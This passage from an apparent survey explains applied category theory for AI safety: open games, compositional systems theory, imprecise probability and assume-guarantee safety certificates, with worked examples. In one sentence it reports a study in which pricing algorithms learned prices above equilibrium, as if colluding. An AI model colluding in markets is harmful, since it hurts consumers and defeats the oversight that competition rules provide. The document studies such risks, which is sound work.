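The institute had to change the engine to return the player's payoff for each strategy as a number, instead of the record about equilibrium. A separate optimizer adjusts the strategy to increase this number, and the process repeats. The optimizer is outside the open-games framework so that it can use faster code.

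This idea took several years to develop. A 2019 attempt was so inefficient that it "almost melted" its author's processor. Tweag's *Learning games with RLlib* (2022) then connected a language for open games to RLlib, a Python library for reinforcement learning, and used the prisoner's dilemma as its example. Category theorists only later explained why the method worked.

In the pilot, the engine could hold one airline's pricing strategy fixed and learn the best response to it, a problem for which dynamic programming has strong guarantees of reaching the right answer. The engine could also train both competitors at once, which has few such guarantees, though the institute says it usually works very well in practice. The institute expected open games to be especially useful for connecting flights, where the markets for different routes affect each other. The post gives no figures for revenue,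 speed or accuracy, and no comparison with an ordinary pricing program. The project shows that people can build such a system with open games, but not that it sets better prices.

### AI decision-makers in markets

The CyberCat Institute's first AI safety proposal was a plan to simulate markets and supply chains in which AI systems make the decisions. The institute's *AI Safety Meets Value Chain Integrity* (2023) argues that decisions that look independent may be connected, because many companies buy the same software or use the same language model.

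An ordinary equilibrium check has a problem when players' decisions always change together. Suppose two companies in a prisoner's dilemma both follow the advice of one model, which always gives them the same answer. Both get 3 if it advises cooperating and 1 if it advises defecting. To test whether cooperation is an equilibrium, the engine would compare 3 with the 5 that a company gets by defecting alone, but neither company can defect alone here. A modeller could instead draw one decision and copy its output to both companies, but would first have to know that they use the same model.

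The proposal includes no simulation with a language model, though the institute had already studied simple pricing algorithms. The institute says that its approach makes economic models "2 orders of magnitude faster and cheaper to build", but gives no measurements to support this. In late 2025, Hadfield and Koh's *An Economy of AI Agents* included how AI agents might interact and shape markets in its list of open questions for economists.

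### Local safety in a global system

Master (2023), in *How to stay locally safe in a global world*, asks how the owner of one machine can tell whether other machines might push it into an unsafe state. The paper models the machines as a network, where each machine has a set of possible states and each connection specifies how one machine's state can affect another's. It uses general state machines instead of open games.

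As an example, suppose a pump can run slowly, run fast or burst, and only the first two are safe. On its own, it only switches between slow and fast. But when it runs fast it can cause a neighbour's valve to shut, and a shut valve can cause the pump to burst. If we follow the path from the pump to itself, then to the valve and back to the pump, the possible states are

{slow} → {slow, fast} → {shut} → {burst}.

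So the pump is safe alone but not in this network. According to Master's theorem, a machine that starts in the set I stays in the safe set P exactly when every path from the machine back to itself takes I to states inside P.

Master calls the proof "half-completed", and one definition needs a small correction because it treats any effect on another machine as leaving the safe set. If the definition is restricted to the states of the machine in question, the theorem is easy to prove, because a state is reachable exactly when some path leads to it. The theorem neatly restates ordinary reachability but does not yet provide a faster way to check it.

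Master's model is also too simple for some important dangers because each effect depends on the state of only one machine. This keeps the combined model small, so ten machines with ten states each need only 100 states instead of their ten billion joint states. But in Spera's example from the first section, two agents reach a forbidden capability only by combining u₁ and u₂. The model can either treat u₁ alone as dangerous, which may cause false alarms, or ignore the combination and miss a real danger.

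### Invariant preferences

CyberCat Institute's *Learning with Invariant Preferences* (2024) proposes designing neural networks that would provably act on chosen preferences whatever they learned in training. The proposal is inspired by networks with built-in symmetries. For example, engineers can design a network that must give an image the same label if the objects in it move to the left. Another paper had recently used category theory to extend this method from symmetries to many other kinds of structure.

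Building in a preference is much harder than building in a symmetry. A symmetry relates a network's outputs to its inputs, so we can prove it holds by examining the network. A preference such as "never enter an occupied room" concerns the world, so a robot that has it may still enter an occupied room if it believes the room is empty. The institute concedes that such a system would be only as safe as its world model is accurate. It would prefer the system to learn this model with provable accuracy, while Davidad's plan has people help write and check one.

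The proposal pitches a project that had no funding at the time, and it contains no model, simulation or theorem. CyberCat Institute's *Categories*, an index of its posts as of December 2025, lists it as the last of three posts under "AI safety". The institute's *Archive of category 'game theory'* lists two posts from 2025, about the pricing engine and revenue management, and none from the first half of 2026. None of these posts reports an alignment result obtained with open games.

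### Tools that do not use category theory

Gambit is a long-established library for building and analysing finite games. Unlike the original Open Game Engine, it can compute equilibria as well as check them. A Gambit tutorial also shows how to train agents in OpenSpiel, a collection of games for machine learning, and compare their strategies with the equilibria. AI safety researchers therefore don't need open games to check whether trained agents play an equilibrium of a small game.

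Causal influence diagrams, another alternative, are graphs with nodes for chance events, decisions and payoffs, and arrows that show what affects what. Suppose a recommender system chooses posts, the posts change a user's interests, and the system's reward depends on the user's later clicks. The graph has a path from the system's decision through the user's interests to its reward, so researchers can see that the system may have an incentive to change those interests before they estimate any probabilities or payoffs.

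Game theorists can also analyse large games in parts without category theory. *Scaling CheckMate for Game-Theoretic Security* (Rain, Brugger and colleagues, 2024) describes a program that checks whether honest users of a financial protocol can lose money and whether anyone can profit by being dishonest. It turns an entire game tree into one large logical problem. Bocevska, Petković Komel and colleagues changed the program to analyse parts of the tree separately and combine the results (*Divide and Conquer*, 2025).

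Labeling each part of a game safe or unsafe is not enough to tell whether the whole game is safe. In a market entry game like the one above, suppose the plan is for the new company to stay out. If it enters, the incumbent can start a price war in which the new company loses money, so the part of the game after entry is unsafe. Yet the whole game is safe in this respect, because the new company can avoid the loss by staying out. Bocevska and colleagues solve this problem by recording whether each part is safe for each player. The part after entry is safe for the incumbent but not for the new company, and the new company decides whether to enter.

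On a version of tic-tac-toe with 549,946 positions, the new program checked three security properties in about 5 seconds each, while the old one took 255 to 287 seconds. It checked a fourth in 37 seconds, while the old one hadn't finished after 8 hours. The new program was slower on a few small problems. It also analysed a Bitcoin payment protocol with more than 144 million positions. The full game didn't fit in 200 gigabytes of storage, so the program analysed 1,440 parts as it generated them and kept only the results.

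Hedges says in a talk summary that traditional game trees are unsuitable for anything larger than toy problems. The payment protocol is a strong counterexample, but its players take turns and see every earlier move, while open games also cover simultaneous moves and private information.

*A Composable Game-Theoretic Framework for Blockchains* (Avarikioti, Fuchsbauer and colleagues, 2025) uses ordinary game-theoretic definitions to study how the layers of a blockchain affect one another. In one of its results, an attacker bribes the people who add blocks to leave out a victim's transaction for 144 blocks. If 2% of the computing power belongs to people who simply take the best fee available at the time, the attack fails when the bribe is less than 36 times the victim's fee. A safety engineer would want this kind of specific guarantee, and it came from a compositional theory that does not use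 open games.

### The cost of finding equilibria

*Game Theory Explorer* (2014), which describes another program for computing equilibria, notes that the computation is intensive for larger games. Writing a game as an open game doesn't change this, because the composition formulas only check a profile that someone has already found, and finding the right profile is the hard part. Each check can take little computation. In the 20-player game mentioned earlier, it means comparing only 20 alternative moves.

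Composition is also unlikely to provide a fast method for finding the equilibria of every open game. Any ordinary game with simultaneous moves is a set of decisions composed in parallel, so such a method would work for every ordinary game too, and computer scientists have strong theoretical reasons to doubt that one exists. Composition can still help with games that have a convenient structure, as it does in CheckMate.

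The main benefit proponents claim for open games is faster modelling. In its post on staking, the CyberCat Institute says that no single model is likely to be the true one, so being able to change a model quickly and try many versions is more important. This is a reasonable goal, but Hedges admits that the tools are still "too intimidating" for the experts meant to use them.

### Equilibrium and trained agents

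Even a correct equilibrium may not predict what trained AI agents will do. For example, a widely cited 2020 study of pricing found that simple learning algorithms settled on prices above the Nash equilibrium, as if colluding. In its proposal on markets, the CyberCat Institute reports that this effect depends on the training method and disappears if the algorithms train independently in simulated markets. The game is the same in both cases, so an equilibrium check would give the same result even though the agents behave differently.

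A Nash equilibrium only rules out gains from deviating alone, but agents may also deviate together. CheckMate has a separate test for groups of players who pool their payoffs. A more basic problem for alignment is that the modeller has to specify each agent's preferences, and we may not know those of a trained system. When there are several equilibria, as in the staking game, we can't predict from the theory which one the agents will reach. *Economic Theory and Game Theory*, a research agenda from the UK government's AI Security Institute, includes questions about how different kinds of misaligned incentives affect outcomes and whether proposals still work under different equilibrium concepts.

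The proponents' best reply is that open games don't require perfectly rational players. Selection functions can describe players with other aims, and the engine lets users choose a different decision-making algorithm for each player. The CyberCat Institute says it could replace a player with a language model in the same way. This would make the engine useful for experiments, but the results might not hold for a different model or training method. A good first experiment would replace the two validators in the staking game with language models and record how often they vote for the attacker's block, which the equilibrium check alone cannot predict.

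## Categorical systems theory: how world models are built from parts

Open games describe situations in which people or programs make choices. A world model must also describe things that make no choices, such as batteries, diseases and the weather, and how they change over time. Categorical systems theory is the branch of applied category theory that studies how to build such systems from parts. Davidad and Lynch relied on it when they proposed assembling large world models from smaller ones. Many of the theory's examples use lenses, as open games do.

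### Machines and wiring diagrams

An interface is the part of a system through which all its interaction with its surroundings passes. For the simplest systems, it consists of a set A of possible inputs and a set O of possible outputs. A Moore machine with this interface has a set S of states and two functions:

- a view from S to O, which reads the output from the state
- an update from S × A to S, which gives the next state when an input arrives

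*Compositionality of Lyapunov functions via assume-guarantee reasoning* (Capucci and Myers, 2026) uses the fact that a Moore machine is a lens. The machine sends its output forward, receives an input back, and responds by moving to its next state.

A wiring diagram shows how the interfaces of several systems connect to form one system. It is also a lens. Its view computes the output of the whole from the outputs of the parts, and its update computes each part's input from the parts' outputs and the input to the whole. To connect machines, we therefore compose their lenses with the diagram's lens.

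### A cascade

Suppose machines X and Y have states x and y. At each step, each machine halves its state and adds its input. Each machine's output is its state. In a cascade, an outside input a goes to X, X's output goes to Y, and the output of the whole is y.

Before we connect them, the two machines side by side have the update

((x, y), (a, m)) ↦ (0.5x + a, 0.5y + m),

where m is the input to Y. The wiring diagram has two maps:

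- view: (x, y) ↦ y
- update: ((x, y), a) ↦ (a, x)

The diagram's update gives a to X and x to Y. To compose the lenses, we put its result (a, x) in place of (a, m), which gives

((x, y), a) ↦ (0.5x + a, 0.5y + x).

If both machines start at zero and a is always 1, the cascade runs like this:

| Step | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| x | 0 | 1 | 1.5 | 1.75 | 1.875 |
| y | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 2.75 |

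Y is still at 0 after one step because it receives the value that X had before the step. A Moore machine's output depends only on its state, not on its current input, so we can connect machines in a loop without making the calculation circular.

We can write the rule for the cascade without lenses, but lenses make the connections a mathematical object separate from the machines. We can then use the same diagram for any other two machines with matching interfaces, and treat the finished cascade as one part of a larger diagram. Capucci and Myers use this separation to prove the safety of connected machines.

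Libkind and Myers connect two counters in the same way. Each has the states 0 and 1 and flips when its input is 1. One counter keeps the units digit of a binary number and sends it to the other, which keeps the twos digit. If the outside input is always 1, the pair runs through 00, 01, 10 and 11, and Libkind and Myers call it a mod 4 counter. This isn't quite right, because if the outside input changes to 0 while the units digit is 1, the twos counter still receives a 1 at every step and keeps flipping. Sending the twos counter the product of the outside input and the units digit fixes this. The connection then does some arithmetic as well as wiring, but it is still a lens and composes in the same way. Capucci and Myers call such general connections "coupling laws".

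### Changing what counts as a change

Many systems don't have one definite next state. Capucci and Myers therefore let the update return a change of state, and the modeller decides what a change is. The modeller also needs a rule that combines a change in one machine and a change in another into a single change for the pair:

| System | A change | Rule for a pair of machines |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary Moore machine | the next state | pair the two states |
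| Nondeterministic machine | a set of possible next states | allow every pair |
| Partially observable Markov process | a probability distribution over next states | multiply the probabilities |
| Differential equation | a velocity | pair the two velocities |

A partially observable Markov decision process, which AI researchers use to model decisions with incomplete information, has a joint distribution over rewards and next states.

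The same wiring diagrams work for all of these. For example, suppose X breaks down with probability 0.1 at each step, which resets x to 0. If x = 1, y = 0 and a = 1, the cascade's next state is (1.5, 1) with probability 0.9 and (0, 1) with probability 0.1.

Multiplying the probabilities assumes that chance events in one machine are independent of those in the other, which was false for the two detectors that shared a power supply.

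Libkind and Myers use "tangency" for the data that fix a class of systems like those in the table. It is their new name for the "dynamical systems doctrine" on which davidad and Lynch based their conjectures. No row in the table covers a power grid, whose state can drift, jitter and jump.

Differential equations came into the theory early. Vagner, Spivak and Lerman (2014), in *Algebras of Open Dynamical Systems on the Operad of Wiring Diagrams*, used wiring diagrams to connect systems of differential equations, with tanks joined by pipes as their example. The cascade above also comes from differential equations:

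dx/dt = a − 0.5x and dy/dt = x − 0.5y.

Euler's method approximates the solution by moving in steps of length h, so that x becomes x + h(a − 0.5x). If h = 1, this is 0.5x + a, the update of machine X, and Y works the same way. Approximating each equation and then connecting the results gives the same cascade as connecting the equations and then approximating the pair. Libkind and Myers cite Euler's method as a translation between two classes of system that respects connections, the kind of translation davidad and Lynch were looking for.

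However, this result is easy to prove directly, because Euler's method uses only the current velocities. The result also doesn't make the approximation accurate. At time 4, the exact solution is about x = 1.73 and y = 2.38, while the cascade gives 1.875 and 2.75. Libkind and Myers expect the more accurate Runge–Kutta methods to fit the theory too. That would be less obvious, because these methods calculate velocities several times within a step, and the parts have to exchange values each time.

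### Systems without inputs and outputs

Some systems, such as Petri nets, have no natural inputs and outputs. A Petri net consists of species and transitions. Each transition uses up members of some species and produces members of the same or other species. In an epidemic model, the species could be susceptible people (S), infected people (I) and recovered people (R). Infection turns S + I into 2I, and recovery turns I into R. If there are 3 susceptible people and 1 infected person, one infection leaves 2 susceptible and 2 infected.

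An open Petri net also has ports that expose some of its species. Libkind and Myers take one net that contains only infection, with ports for S and I, and another that contains only recovery, with ports for I and R. An undirected wiring diagram joins the two ports for I. This merges the two copies of I into one species and gives the standard SIR model of an epidemic. The nets interact by sharing this species rather than by sending each other signals.

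Other systems interact by sharing variables. Suppose a battery's voltage V and current J obey V = 9 − J, and a lamp's obey V = 2J. If we connect them, both equations must hold, so J = 3 and V = 6. Calling the current an output of the battery and an input of the lamp, or the other way round, would be artificial. The control theorist Jan Willems based a general approach on this idea. He described a system by the histories its variables can have, and connecting two systems leaves only the histories that both allow.

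Corfield (2026), in *Philosophical Applied Category Theory*, asks what the difference between directed and undirected wiring implies about causation. He notes that some researchers found it helpful to discard causality when studying linear systems, although causal terms are common in everyday, legal and medical language. A model for controlling an electricity grid needs both kinds of wiring, because circuit laws relate voltages and currents without a direction, but a controller observes some quantities and sets others. Corfield points to several attempts to merge the two kinds or translate between them, including one by Libkind.

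### Maps between systems

Besides putting systems together, we need maps between them to describe how a system behaves or to justify replacing a detailed model with a simple one. A map from one Moore machine to another translates states, outputs and inputs. It has to preserve outputs, and updating then translating must give the same result as translating then updating.

Suppose that X actually consists of two units with values x₁ and x₂. Each keeps half of its value and adds half of a, and the output of X is x₁ + x₂. The next total is

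(0.5x₁ + 0.5a) + (0.5x₂ + 0.5a) = 0.5(x₁ + x₂) + a.

This is the original rule for X, so adding the two values is a map from the detailed model to the simple one. Such a map is a coarse-graining, because it discards how the total is divided. If the first unit kept only 0.4 of its value, the next total would be 0.4x₁ + 0.5x₂ + a. We couldn't calculate that from the current total alone, so adding the values would no longer be a map. We could still use a nondeterministic model in which a total of x leads to anything between 0.4x + a and 0.5x + a. If the values are never negative, this range includes every next total the detailed model can produce.

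A trajectory, which is one possible history of a system, is also a map. A clock can be modelled as a machine with states 0, 1, 2 and so on, which adds 1 at every tick. A map from the clock to the cascade assigns a state of the cascade to each time, and the condition on updates ensures that each state leads to the next. The table of x and y above is the beginning of such a map. Similarly, a steady state is a map from a machine with only one state. With a constant input of 1, X has the steady state 2, in which it outputs 2. With a constant input of 2, Y has the steady state 4, so (2, 4) is a steady state of the cascade.

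Libkind and Myers also give a map from the SIR model to the SIS model, in which people who recover become susceptible again. The map sends both S and R to S. Every sequence of infections and recoveries in the SIR model has a counterpart in the SIS model, so any upper limit on the number of infected people in the SIS model also holds in the SIR model. Some sequences in the SIS model have no counterpart in the SIR model, because the SIS model also allows reinfection. Starting with 3 susceptible people and 1 infected person, the SIR model allows at most 3 infections, while the SIS model allows any number.

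### The double operadic theory of systems

Before Libkind and Myers, category theorists mostly described systems with operads or monoidal categories. An operad is like a category, except that its arrows can have several inputs. When operads describe systems, the inputs are the interfaces of the parts, and the arrows are wiring diagrams that show how to connect them. An algebra for the operad assigns each interface a set of systems and each wiring diagram a function that builds the whole system from its parts. This keeps the wiring diagram separate from the parts, but it provides no maps between the systems in a set.

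A monoidal category represents systems as arrows, so every system must have an input side and an output side. The plan for connecting systems is not a separate object, and ordinary monoidal categories don't include maps between systems.

Other researchers had already tried to add the missing maps. According to Libkind and Myers, Baez and colleagues added them for operads, but only between systems with the same interface. This excludes trajectories, because a clock and a cascade have different interfaces. Courser allowed different interfaces in the monoidal approach, but still had to divide each interface into inputs and outputs.

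The double operadic theory of systems (DOTS) combines the advantages of both approaches. It uses double categories, which have objects, two kinds of arrow between them, and squares that specify when arrows of the two kinds are compatible. In DOTS, the objects are interfaces. One kind of arrow is an interaction, such as a wiring diagram, and the other is a map between interfaces. A module of systems adds the systems themselves and the maps between them, and specifies how interactions act on both. Applying an interaction to systems produces the composite system, and applying it to maps between the parts produces a map between the composites.

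This last feature lets us simplify X inside any larger diagram without rechecking the rest. The map that adds x₁ and x₂ involves only X, but in a module of systems it automatically gives a map from the detailed cascade to the simple one, which sends (x₁, x₂, y) to (x₁ + x₂, y).

Libkind and Myers also provide recipes, called doctrines, for constructing a module of systems from a small amount of data. They give one for generalized Moore machines, one for systems that share variables, and one for systems glued together at ports. These recipes could save work for developers of modelling software such as CatColab, which has to support many kinds of model.

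Modules of systems are less suitable when there is no common clock. Computers on a network, unlike X and Y, don't all update at the same moment. Corfield quotes Myers as saying that modules work well for systems with a global notion of time, and algebras for double operads for systems where time is distributed. Despite the name of their theory, Libkind and Myers work with modules and leave a formal comparison with double operads to later work.

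DOTS unifies a wide range of systems. Libkind and Myers say they aim to organize the field, and many of their examples restate or extend earlier theories. The rule for simplifying a part inside a larger system is the most practical result here, but computer scientists had already proved similar rules for particular kinds of state machine. So a general proof mainly helps engineers who use many kinds of system together.

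### Markov categories

When a model includes random events, we have to specify when two parts use the same random value. A Markov category is a monoidal category in which we can copy and discard values, and running a process and discarding its result is the same as never running it.

Copying lets us define a deterministic process without mentioning probabilities. A process is deterministic if running it once and copying the result is the same as copying the input and running it on each copy. A fair coin toss fails this test because copies of a single toss always agree, while two separate tosses agree only half the time.

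The category containing the fault detector and its controller in the first section is a Markov category. *Random Variables, Conditional Independence and Categories of Abstract Sample Spaces* (2025) gives other examples, including one whose processes multiply their input by a matrix and add normally distributed noise. *Partializations of Markov categories* (2025) includes one whose processes have several possible results without probabilities. A theorem about all Markov categories applies to each of these.

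### Mixing known and unknown probabilities

Davidad's plan also requires models that combine known probabilities with unknown ones, which economists call Knightian uncertainty. It is surprisingly hard to combine the two in a way that respects composition, as Liell-Cock and Staton explain in *Compositional imprecise probability* (2024).

In their main example, we toss a fair coin. The result is red or green if it lands heads, and red or blue if it lands tails. In each case, an unknown choice determines whether the result is red. If the same choice applies to both cases, green and blue always have equal probabilities. If each case has its own choice, those probabilities can differ. For example, the result could be green on heads and red on tails, so red and green would each have probability 0.5 and blue would never occur.

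This can affect what we can guarantee. Suppose we gain a point for green and lose a point for blue. The expected score is exactly 0 with one unknown choice, but can be anything from −0.5 to 0.5 with two.

Liell-Cock and Staton want their theory to obey two familiar laws. First, the order of unrelated steps shouldn't matter, and we should be able to add or remove steps whose results nobody uses. Second, if both branches of an if-statement begin with the same step, we should be able to move that step in front of the if-statement, or back into the branches. Together, these laws erase the difference between one unknown choice and two:

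1. Start with one unknown choice, then a coin toss.
2. Move the choice after the toss, and then into both branches.
3. Each branch now makes its own choice, and nothing records that these were once the same, so we can give their results different variable names.
4. Add the other branch's choice to each branch as an unused step, and move both choices back in front of the toss. There are now two separate choices.

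The usual approach, a monad of convex sets of probability distributions, avoids this by giving up part of the first law. Liell-Cock and Staton instead attach a permanent name to each unknown choice. If a choice moves into both branches, it has the same name in each, so we know it is one choice. Both laws hold as long as we keep track of the names.

They prove that their method never gives a wider range of probabilities than composing the parts in the usual way. In the example, it can show that the score is 0, whereas the usual method gives a range from −0.5 to 0.5. They also prove that ignoring any more of the information in the names would break either the laws or the connection to sets of distributions.

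If modellers don't know whether two unknown choices are the same, they should give them different names. Different names allow every combination, including those in which the choices agree, so using them can weaken a guarantee but not make it false. The names don't apply to ordinary random steps, which are independent unless modellers connect them.

Liell-Cock and Staton (2026), in *Imprecise Probabilistic Programming, Precisely (Functional Pearl)*, turned this theory into a small programming language inside Haskell. In one example, a robot has to advance two places in two moves, and each move succeeds with an unknown probability between 0.6 and 0.9, so the robot arrives with a probability between 0.6² = 0.36 and 0.9² = 0.81.

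To find an exact range, the program tries every combination of extremes for the unknown choices. Two choices require 4 calculations, but 40 would require about a trillion. Interval arithmetic needs only one pass and gives a range that always contains the exact one, though it may be wider. The program can also search for the worst case by gradually adjusting the unknown probabilities.

The published example of this search contains a mistake. A robot crossing a road scores 10 if it reaches the far side, −10 if it stops in the middle and 0 if it is still at the start. Liell-Cock and Staton report that its worst expected score after two moves is 4.5. But the ranges they give allow the robot to advance with probability 0.5 at each move and otherwise stay where it is. It then reaches the far side with probability 0.25 and stops in the middle with probability 0.5, so its expected score is

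10 × 0.25 − 10 × 0.5 = −2.5.

Perhaps they changed the program after calculating the result. This mistake would be dangerous in a safety case, because the real worst case is worse than the reported one.

The 2024 theory covers only finitely many outcomes and unknown choices. Liell-Cock and Staton left continuous quantities and programs that can repeat without limit to later work, and a model of an electricity grid would probably need both. *Composable Uncertainty in Symmetric Monoidal Categories for Design Problems* (2026) instead adds uncertainty to an existing category of systems. For example, a modeller could assign a probability of 0.7 to a Petri net in which recovery brings immunity, and 0.3 to one in which it doesn't. Continuous distributions are also difficult for this approach.

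Category theory helped expose a problem in this case. Liell-Cock and Staton wanted the laws of a Markov category with if-statements. Checking those laws showed that the usual monad doesn't allow unrelated steps to be reordered, which apparently contradicts a published lemma. The solution is less specific to category theory, since programmers already named random choices in practical probabilistic languages.

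### Emergence

The philosopher C. D. Broad argued in 1925 that some properties of a whole are emergent, meaning that we couldn't deduce them even from complete knowledge of its parts in isolation or in other wholes. Corfield quotes this definition and suggests two ways to look for emergence in a double category. One is to check whether composition is lax, so that combining the parts' behaviours doesn't give all the behaviour of the whole. The other is to compare the result of simplifying the whole with the result of simplifying its parts and then connecting them.

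If the two machines from the cascade start at 1 and receive no input, their values shrink toward zero: 1, 0.5, 0.25 and so on. If we connect them in a ring, so that each receives the other's output, their values keep growing instead: 1, 1.5, 2.25, 3.375 and so on. The same kind of feedback makes sound grow louder when a microphone is too close to its loudspeaker. We couldn't have predicted this growth from knowing only that each machine settles down on its own.

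But the growth isn't emergent in Broad's sense, because the machines' update rules and the wiring diagram determine it completely. In fact, we only need to know that each machine eventually doubles a constant input. If a fraction c of Y's output returns to X, the amplification around the ring is 2 × 2 × c. The ring settles if this is less than 1, that is, if c is less than 0.25.

Simplifying the parts first can also give a different result from simplifying the whole. Suppose two machines both pass on the same signal, which is between 0 and 1, and a third subtracts one output from the other. The answer is always 0. But if we describe the first two machines only by the range of their outputs, the answer could be anything from −1 to 1. This description loses the fact that the two outputs are equal, just as the usual treatment of unknown choices loses the fact that two choices are the same. Both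 errors are cautious because they only add possible outcomes.

Corfield notes that philosophers now ask more often whether a phenomenon can depend on its parts and yet be autonomous. For example, the total x₁ + x₂ depends on the values of both units but follows a rule that involves only the total. A coarse-graining map shows exactly when a higher-level description is autonomous in this sense.

DOTS has no place for emergence in Broad's strict sense. Libkind and Myers assume that systems interact only through their interfaces, so the description of a part must already include how it would respond to anything that could reach it. A finished model can meet this requirement, but its builders may not know enough about the parts to write such descriptions. Engineers could test a battery alone for years without learning how it behaves beside a burning one. Similarly, developers who test an AI agent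 alone may not learn how it responds to messages from a thousand copies of itself.

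## Proofs of safety that carry over from parts to wholes

A world model built from connected machines usually has too many joint states for an engineer to prove it safe by examining each one. With assume-guarantee reasoning, the engineer instead proves something about each machine separately and then checks that the results fit together. Capucci and Myers put this method into categorical form in April 2026. Other researchers have written programs that check systems described by string diagrams.

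### Assumptions and guarantees

Few machines are safe in every environment. Machine X, the first machine in the cascade from the last section, halves its state and adds its input, so a large enough input will push the state past any limit. We can therefore prove a limit on the state only if we assume one on the inputs. If the inputs stay between −1 and 1, the state stays between −2 and 2. The condition on the inputs is X's assumption, and the limit on its outputs is its guarantee.

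Capucci and Myers credit this method to the computer scientist Amir Pnueli, who formulated it in 1985. It became a central technique in model checking, where a program checks all of a system's possible behaviours against a specification. Researchers later developed ways to find suitable assumptions automatically. In the heater example, the verdict "safe" held too little information about each part to be combined. An assumption and a guarantee record more than that verdict, but far less than a full description of the part.

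### Certifying a machine

To certify a machine, Capucci and Myers choose a set of safe states φ, an assumption α about its inputs and a guarantee γ about its outputs. If the machine has update u and view v, two implications must hold for every state s and input i:

- if φ(s) and α(i), then φ(u(s, i))
- if φ(s), then γ(v(s))

So an acceptable input never takes a safe state to an unsafe one, and a safe state always produces an acceptable output. A machine that starts in a safe state therefore stays in safe states as long as its inputs are acceptable.

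These ranges work for the two machines in the cascade:

| Machine | Assumed input | Safe states | Guaranteed output |
|---|---|---|---|
| X | −1 to 1 | −2 to 2 | −2 to 2 |
| Y | −2 to 2 | −4 to 4 | −4 to 4 |

X passes because 0.5 × 2 + 1 = 2, and Y passes because 0.5 × 4 + 2 = 4. Each machine outputs its state, so the implication about outputs is immediate.

Capucci and Myers noticed that the two implications have the same form as the machine's own functions. The implication about the update starts from a state and an input, and the one about the view starts from a state alone. A certified machine is therefore a Moore machine in another category, where each set has some elements marked as acceptable and functions must send acceptable elements to acceptable elements. These machines also compose as lenses, which gives a rule for composing certificates.

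### Certifying the connections

The wiring diagram needs a certificate of its own. It must satisfy two conditions:

- the guarantees of the parts imply the guarantee of the whole
- the guarantees of the parts, together with the assumption about the whole, imply the assumptions of the parts

In the cascade, X receives the outside input a, which we assume is between −1 and 1. Y receives X's output, which is between −2 and 2, the range assumed for Y's input. The whole has the same output as Y, which is between −4 and 4. By the composition rule, certified parts in a certified diagram form a certified whole. So if |a| ≤ 1 at every step, and |x| ≤ 2 and |y| ≤ 4 at the start, these bounds on x and y always hold. Tighter bounds would fail, because a constant input of 1 brings the cascade arbitrarily close to x = 2 and y = 4.

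We can check the diagram without looking inside the machines. Suppose we replace Y with a version that keeps only a quarter of its state at each step. Since 0.25 × 4 + 2 = 3, the new version satisfies the same assumption and guarantee, so the certificate for the cascade still holds.

### Transferring a certificate

Capucci and Myers's other rule lets an engineer certify a simple model and transfer the result to a detailed one. Suppose σ is a map from the detailed machine to the simple one, of the kind described in the last section. If the simple machine is certified with safe states φ, the detailed machine is certified too, and its safe states are those that σ maps into φ. The assumption and guarantee carry over in the same way.

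In the last section's example, X is a simple model of two units, and σ adds their values x₁ and x₂. The certificate for X shows that x₁ + x₂ stays between −2 and 2. This doesn't limit the units individually, so the state x₁ = 100, x₂ = −100 counts as safe because the sum is 0. If a unit overheats when its value exceeds 10, the engineer needs a different certificate, which the simple model can't provide.

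The rules also cover machines with several possible next states, but the modeller has to decide when such a change counts as safe. The strictest choice requires every possible next state to be safe. If X sometimes breaks down and resets to 0, its certificate still holds, because 0 is within the bounds. If a breakdown could send it to 5, the certificate would fail even if the chance were one in a billion. Certificates like "stops a faulty unit with probability at least 0.88" need numbers instead of a yes-or-no test. Capucci and Myers say partially observable Markov decision processes are the example they most want to develop further.

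### Adding feedback

Now suppose that part of Y's output returns to X, so that X receives a + g·y instead of a. The certificates for X and Y don't change, but we have to check the new diagram. X assumes that its input is between −1 and 1. Since |y| ≤ 4, this is certain to hold if

4|g| + |a| ≤ 1.

If g = 0.2, the feedback can contribute up to 0.8, so the outside input must stay between −0.2 and 0.2. To allow outside inputs up to 1, an engineer can recertify the machines with wider bounds, |x| ≤ 10 and |y| ≤ 20. X then has to accept inputs up to 1 + 0.2 × 20 = 5, and it does, because 0.5 × 10 + 5 = 10.

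If g = 0.3, wider bounds don't help. Suppose the bounds are |x| ≤ p and |y| ≤ q, with no outside input. X's certificate requires 0.3q ≤ 0.5p, and Y's requires p ≤ 0.5q. Together these give 0.3q ≤ 0.25q, which is impossible for any positive q. The method correctly produces no certificate here, because the matrix that updates x and y has an eigenvalue of 0.5 + √0.3, or about 1.048, so some starting states grow by about 4.8% at every step without limit.

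If g = −0.3, the feedback opposes the existing motion, and the system is stable. Both eigenvalues have modulus √0.55, or about 0.742, so x and y shrink toward zero. But the interval calculation uses only the size of g, not its sign, so it leads to the same contradiction. If the system starts at x = 2 and y = −4, x first rises to 2.2, which breaks the original bound, and then falls to 1.1 and −0.11. The only pair of intervals that works is the trivial one, in which both values are always zero.

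We can still prove that this system is stable if we consider both machines together. Let V = x² + 0.3y². After one step, V becomes

(0.5x − 0.3y)² + 0.3(x + 0.5y)² = 0.55x² + 0.165y² = 0.55V.

The xy terms cancel, so V falls by 45% at every step. Separate intervals for x and y can't capture this cancellation because they don't record how the two values are related.

The interval method is therefore sound but incomplete. Everything it certifies is safe, but it fails to certify some safe systems. With no outside input, the loop settles for every g between −0.75 and 0.25, but interval bounds exist only for g between −0.25 and 0.25, half of that range. When the method fails, the engineer can't tell whether the design is dangerous or the description of the parts is too crude.

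### Why the circular assumptions are harmless

The feedback certificate looks circular, because X's guarantee depends on Y's and Y's depends on X's. Circular arguments can easily fail. Suppose two devices instantly output whatever they receive, and each feeds its output to the other. Each satisfies the guarantee that if its input is at most 1, its output is at most 1. But both could carry the value 100 without violating either guarantee.

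Capucci and Myers's certificates avoid this because a machine's guarantee depends only on its current state. At the start, both states are safe, so both outputs are acceptable. The inputs each machine receives are therefore acceptable too, which makes both next states safe. The same argument applies at every later step, by induction over time, and the argument for each machine relies only on what has already been proved about the other. The devices that carry the value 100 have no state to start the induction from.

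This works for properties such as "x never exceeds 2", which a system can only violate at some definite step. It doesn't work for promises that something will eventually happen. If two people each promise to reply eventually once the other has replied, both can keep their promises without either ever replying.

### Lyapunov functions and input-to-state stability

The function V above is a Lyapunov function. Such a function assigns each state of a system a number, which is zero at a chosen resting point and positive everywhere else. If the number always falls as the system moves, the system approaches its resting point. Lyapunov functions are useful because engineers can check them from the equations of motion without solving the equations. Libkind and Myers count them among the maps between systems that a good theory should include.

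A system that receives inputs may never come to rest. The control theorist Eduardo Sontag therefore introduced input-to-state stability in 1989. A system has this property if, for every starting state and input,

|x(t)| ≤ κ₁(κ₂(|x(0)|) e^(−t)) + κ₃(M),

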